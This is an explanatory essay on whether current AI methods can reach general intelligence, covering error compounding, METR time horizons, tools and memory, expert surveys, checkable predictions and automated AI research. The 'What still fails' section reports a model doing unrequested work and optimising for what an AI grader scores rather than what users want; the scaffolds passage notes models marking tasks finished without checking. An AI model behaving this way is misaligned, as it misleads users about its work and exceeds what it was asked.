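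Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, it could make new tasks possible. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step task, its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 10²⁶. At 95% per step, it is 36%. These studies used models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on leading companies' models because the companies do not release the versions from before post-training.

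### Do errors compound?

LeCun objects that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n.

| Error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula is correct if errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to repair. The last assumption is the weakest, because a model can detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error on one token in 1,000 but repairs 95% of those errors. The rate of lasting errors falls to one in 20,000 tokens, and the chance of completing 10,000 tokens without a lasting error rises from 0.005% to 61%.

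To fix an error, a model must first detect it, and training does not always improve detection. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in worked problems and used probes to test whether a model with about a billion parameters represented them internally. The probes scored about 0.8 throughout reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model detected many of the mistakes but did not get better at detecting them. Detecting an error is also not always enough to fix it. When Sun and colleagues told their model which tests its program had failed, it often kept the same wrong solution.

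### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has measured how success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve relating the models' success to how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

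Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its 80% horizon should be just under a third of its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes here. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant failure rate, which LeCun's formula predicts for any one model.

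But the failure rate has fallen quickly. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which implies that its failure rate per minute of human work was about a twelfth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. LeCun is right that long tasks are harder, but the formula sets no lasting limit if developers can keep reducing e. The horizons cannot show how much of the improvement came from making fewer mistakes and how much from repairing more of them. Some must have come from repair, because programming agents routinely write code that fails its tests and then fix it.

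A model can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable. If the failure rate were constant, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of about four hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. A company might accept 80% reliability for a draft that someone will check, but not for payments that nobody reviews.

METR's measurements have also reached the limits of its tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Most of these tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days' work in any office job.

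### What tools and memory add

The fairest way to measure a tool is to test the same model with and without it.

| Addition | Model and task | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Codex on school mathematics with large numbers | 23% | 61% |
| Web browsing | GPT-4o on facts that are hard to find | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Memory features | Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
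| Memory features | GPT-6.2 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 54.9% | 98.2% |

In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, write its solutions as programs, which an interpreter then ran to do the arithmetic. This removed arithmetic as a source of error, but Codex still had to reason about which calculation the problem required.

A tool helps little if the model cannot use it well. *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests web browsing with questions whose answers are easy to check but take a long search to find. Browsing barely helped GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained to search persistently, scored about 50%. Deep Research also used a stronger model, so the difference does not reflect training alone, but it shows that access to the web was not GPT-4o's main problem.

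In 2025, Anthropic tested context management and notes on its own set of long search tasks. Deleting old tool results from the context improved performance by 29%, and adding a file for notes raised the gain to 39%. The exact figures warrant some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product.

The ARC-AGI-3 results in the table show how much memory features can matter, as they did for the original Astra. Infobae reports the result for Fable, and thezvi reports the one for Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol with memory features beat the larger GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% without them. The features also cut the cost of Astra's run from $24,200 to $4,100.

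Scaffolds have also reduced some failures in ordinary work. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, writes that until 2025 models often marked tasks as finished without checking them, lost information from the middle of long jobs and failed to recover from tool errors. Scaffolds now check the work before marking a task as done, save notes outside the model and give parts of a job to copies of the model that start with an empty context. He says all three failures have become less common but none has disappeared.

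### Does outside help count?

According to Infobae, Marcus calls such additions "patches" and thinks developers should start again. By contrast, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness, so the notes and tools are part of the system.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he can always consult it and trusts its contents. A scaffold's notes could count as part of a model's memory for the same reason, provided the model reliably has access to them and uses them.

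Hendrycks and colleagues take a stricter view in their definition of AGI. They warn that a huge context can disguise a lack of long-term memory, and that search can disguise poor recall. Their warning makes sense for a test of which abilities a model has, but a test of what work a system can do should let it use its notes, just as a test of an accountant's work should allow a spreadsheet.

Whether a model with tools counts as a general system depends largely on who adapts the tools to each task. A code interpreter that comes with every copy of the model is part of a general system, but if engineers have to write new rules and checks for every occupation, the system depends on their intelligence as well as its own. A fair comparison would therefore give the model and a person the same general tools, and count any preparation that people do for a particular task as outside help.

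### What still fails

Tools have not made models' judgment reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi found bad at working out what users want, also tends to do work that nobody asked for. Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, reported that nobody there who tried Astra switched back to it. The company found that Astra stopped too early when building complete programs and was worse at writing than before. Other users praised its mathematics, and some got good results by having another model assign it narrow tasks and monitor its work. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, but they suggest that a scaffold can make up for some bad judgment if it includes a model with better judgment.

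This problem is hard to train away because a program can check a proof but cannot establish that an essay is worth reading or that a business plan is wise. Developers can have another model grade the work, but training then rewards whatever that model scores highly. Thezvi thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. The same difficulty affects error correction, since a model that cannot distinguish a good plan from a bad one will not detect when it should backtrack.

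Agents also easily lose lessons between sessions, since notes preserve facts better than a sense of what someone likes. An agent could save a hundred examples of an editor's decisions, but it would have to find the relevant ones and work out the pattern again each time.

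## What experts expect and what each side predicts

Most researchers in the best-known survey on the subject doubted that scaling current methods would produce AGI, yet typical forecasts put its arrival well within this century. These views are compatible, because a researcher who thinks that two ideas are missing and that someone will find them by 2040 would call scaling unlikely to work and still give an early date.

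### Surveys about method

In the best-known survey, AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked 475 people how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". "Current approaches" covered all of AI, not only language models, but it is less clear whether "scaling" meant larger pretraining alone or more reinforcement learning as well.

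The answers are also old. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel behind the survey worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when developers had just begun training models to reason at length. The panel listed long-term planning, continual learning and memory for events among the missing abilities. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but their weights still normally stay fixed after release. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, so the survey provides little evidence of what researchers at the leading developers think.

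Opinion was more divided in a smaller survey from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 52% said it does, 19% said current methods are enough and 26% said they might be. The fall from 76% to 52% doesn't reliably show that opinion changed, because the questions and samples differed, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten points.

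The same survey confirms that people's views on whether current methods are enough don't determine when they expect AGI. About 66% of respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. The answers were not entirely consistent, however, since about 23 people said AGI already existed but only 20 said that current methods were enough to reach it.

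### Surveys about dates

The two main surveys on when general intelligence might arrive come from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026. The institute published its panel's results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

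| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | December 2024 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Who answered | 1,580 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023 | AI experts on the panel |
| What has to happen | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Most panelists agree that a system on sale can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost |
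| Median date | 2042 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the panel gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

AI Impacts' earlier date is surprising because its respondents answered more than a year before the institute's panel and its standard is stricter in most ways. That standard covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The difference probably comes from who answered and how each organisation worded its question. The institute also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which might be some years after AGI arrives.

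The wording of a question can greatly affect the forecast. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found a similar gap. The date for every task moved by only 19 years between the first survey and the latest, from 2061 to 2042. The trend towards earlier dates is therefore more informative than any particular date.

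### How far to trust the forecasts

Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey replied. Its researchers think the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where it recruited respondents. People at those companies know more about unreleased systems but have a financial incentive to be optimistic, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

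Forecasters have also underestimated some recent progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI, because the tournament had 172 questions and about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

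A more recent forecast may also prove too cautious. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left.

Both forecasts were about tasks whose answers software or judges can check. Even if forecasters tend to be too cautious about such tasks, that is only a weak reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, because that date depends on performance in every desk occupation.

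Company leaders, by contrast, have predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported passing that level for its own code in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its dates earlier, but none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

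### Where six leading researchers stand

Amodei, who thinks current methods may be enough, is the most confident of the six. At the Davos meeting, he forecast that AI would do Nobel-level research within two years. At the same meeting, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" was over and the field had returned to an "age of research". He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stall, because models generalise much worse than people do. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

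Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving research, had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents could not yet do an employee's job, partly because they could not remember what someone taught them. He considered these problems difficult but solvable, and he expected researchers to still be training large neural networks by gradient descent ten years later.

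LeCun and Sutton still want larger changes: a learned world model for planning in LeCun's case, and networks that never stop learning in Sutton's.

None of the six thinks larger pretraining alone will be enough, and none argues that people need to build symbols into a system's reasoning by hand. Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy and Sutton consider lasting learning an important gap, while Amodei considers it less essential. The six therefore disagree mainly about how much developers will have to change, and whether they can adapt a language model or need to start again.

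### Predictions that can be checked

Some of these researchers have made predictions specific enough to test. For example, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Amodei said in January 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The table shows where these predictions stood in early December 2026.

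| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model will not learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | None | Training on text alone | Failed as worded, since ChatGPT could soon answer the question |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not stated | Missed; Musk himself announced superintelligence only in November 2026 |
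| Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | AI will do at least eight of ten set tasks (Brundage) or fewer (Marcus) | End of 2027 | Any AI system | Open |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything | End of 2027 | Current methods, possibly extended | Open |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible will use a language model as a system's central component | 2028 to 2030 | A new architecture | Open, but language models are still central to the leading products |
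| Sutton, September 2025 | Systems that learn from experience will replace language models | None | Continual reinforcement learning | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI will do Nobel-level research in several fields | January 2028 | Current methods, possibly extended | Open; the best evidence is in mathematics |
| Chollet, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 will last about a year | Early 2027 | Any AI system | Too slow; Astra scored 62.7% with the plain harness within six months |
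| Silver, 2026 | His company will have "extremely strong evidence" for its approach | About October 2027 | Reinforcement learning without human data | Open, with no public results |

Marcus's bet with Brundage is the most detailed of these commitments. The ten tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without inventing facts.
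4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery.
10. Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check.

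If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Judged on money alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%.

Tasks 7 to 9 require prize-level work with little or no human involvement. Brundage will lose unless AI does at least one of them, even if it does the other seven tasks. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is the closest candidate so far, but a mathematician chose the approach, so Marcus could object that people were too involved. Astra's performance on unfamiliar ARC games is relevant to task 4, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. OpenAI's Lean proofs are relevant to task 10, but they do not show that a system can translate any proof in the literature.

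These predictions are better tests of what AI systems can do than of whether current methods are enough. Suppose that in 2027, within Amodei's deadline, a language model that updates its own weights shows the abilities he predicted. Amodei could say that current methods had succeeded with a small extension, while Sutton could say that continual learning had been the missing idea. A bet that settled their disagreement would have to specify which changes still counted as current methods.

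### Could AI find the missing idea?

Some people think the sceptics could be right about today's systems and still be wrong about how soon AGI will arrive. Their argument is that AI needs only to become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing:

1. If current methods lack something that general intelligence needs, research can find it.
2. Current methods can produce systems that do much of this research.
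3. Shortages of computation, data or human judgment will not hold the research back for long.
4. Therefore current methods can lead to AGI, even if the first AGI uses a different method.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that current methods are enough. If a language model invented the architecture LeCun is looking for, he would have been right that language models could not reach general intelligence themselves. But a company with such a model would not need to settle that dispute before building AGI.

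The leading developers report that AI already does a large share of their work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected their figures:

- By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase.
- In August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.
- OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November.

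These figures measure activity better than discovery. A day of agent work may achieve much less than a researcher's day, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. Surveys of staff are not much better evidence. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in one that Anthropic had used to assess the risk from automated research. METR's earlier studies had also found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

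More code does not mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to use Anthropic's coding figures to estimate the gain in its researchers' output, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time on coding and cannot speed up the other half, even instant coding will only double their output. Coding ten times faster would multiply it by 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

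There is better evidence that AI can do parts of research besides coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. In some settings, these systems are also better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, think full automation of AI R&D within a few years is a serious possibility.

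### Does the loop sustain itself?

The argument is strongest if each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this process would keep accelerating without more staff or computation. Their basic condition is:

a + (b × c) > 1

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic progress when algorithms become 1% more efficient and AI's abilities stay the same.
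- *b* is the percentage change in that rate when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage change in AI's abilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

In an invented example where *a* is 0.3, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8. Algorithms still improve, but their growth rate falls over time. If better AI raises *b* to 1.6, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. The total can fall again when something else, such as the computation needed for experiments, becomes scarce.

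Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from real data. For AI progress to sustain itself, each additional point on Epoch's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

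This estimate depends partly on how much engineers think AI helps them, the kind of evidence METR distrusts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR reported more recently, in November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems were probably contributing to the speedup. But progress can become twice as fast without becoming self-sustaining, especially if the company is also adding staff and computation.

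Automated research could speed up the search for a missing idea without becoming a self-sustaining process. If people would need ten years to find the idea, doubling the speed of research would cut the search to five. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is good evidence against an explosion of progress so far, but much weaker evidence against the argument from automated research.

A more serious problem is that AI may speed up the wrong kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computation, such as making existing code run faster. Some of these gains are limited, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Testing a new architecture takes more computation, because a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research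 computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If so, faster researchers might just wait longer for chips.

People also still choose the direction of research. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was deciding what to investigate. If current methods are missing something fundamental, that decision matters most. Agents that inherit their developers' assumptions could explore the existing approach faster without questioning it, and Sutton has the same worry about human researchers. The most direct evidence that agents can move beyond those assumptions would be an AI system proposing, on its own, a training method or architecture that gives models an ability they now lack, such as learning a job over months without forgetting what they already know.
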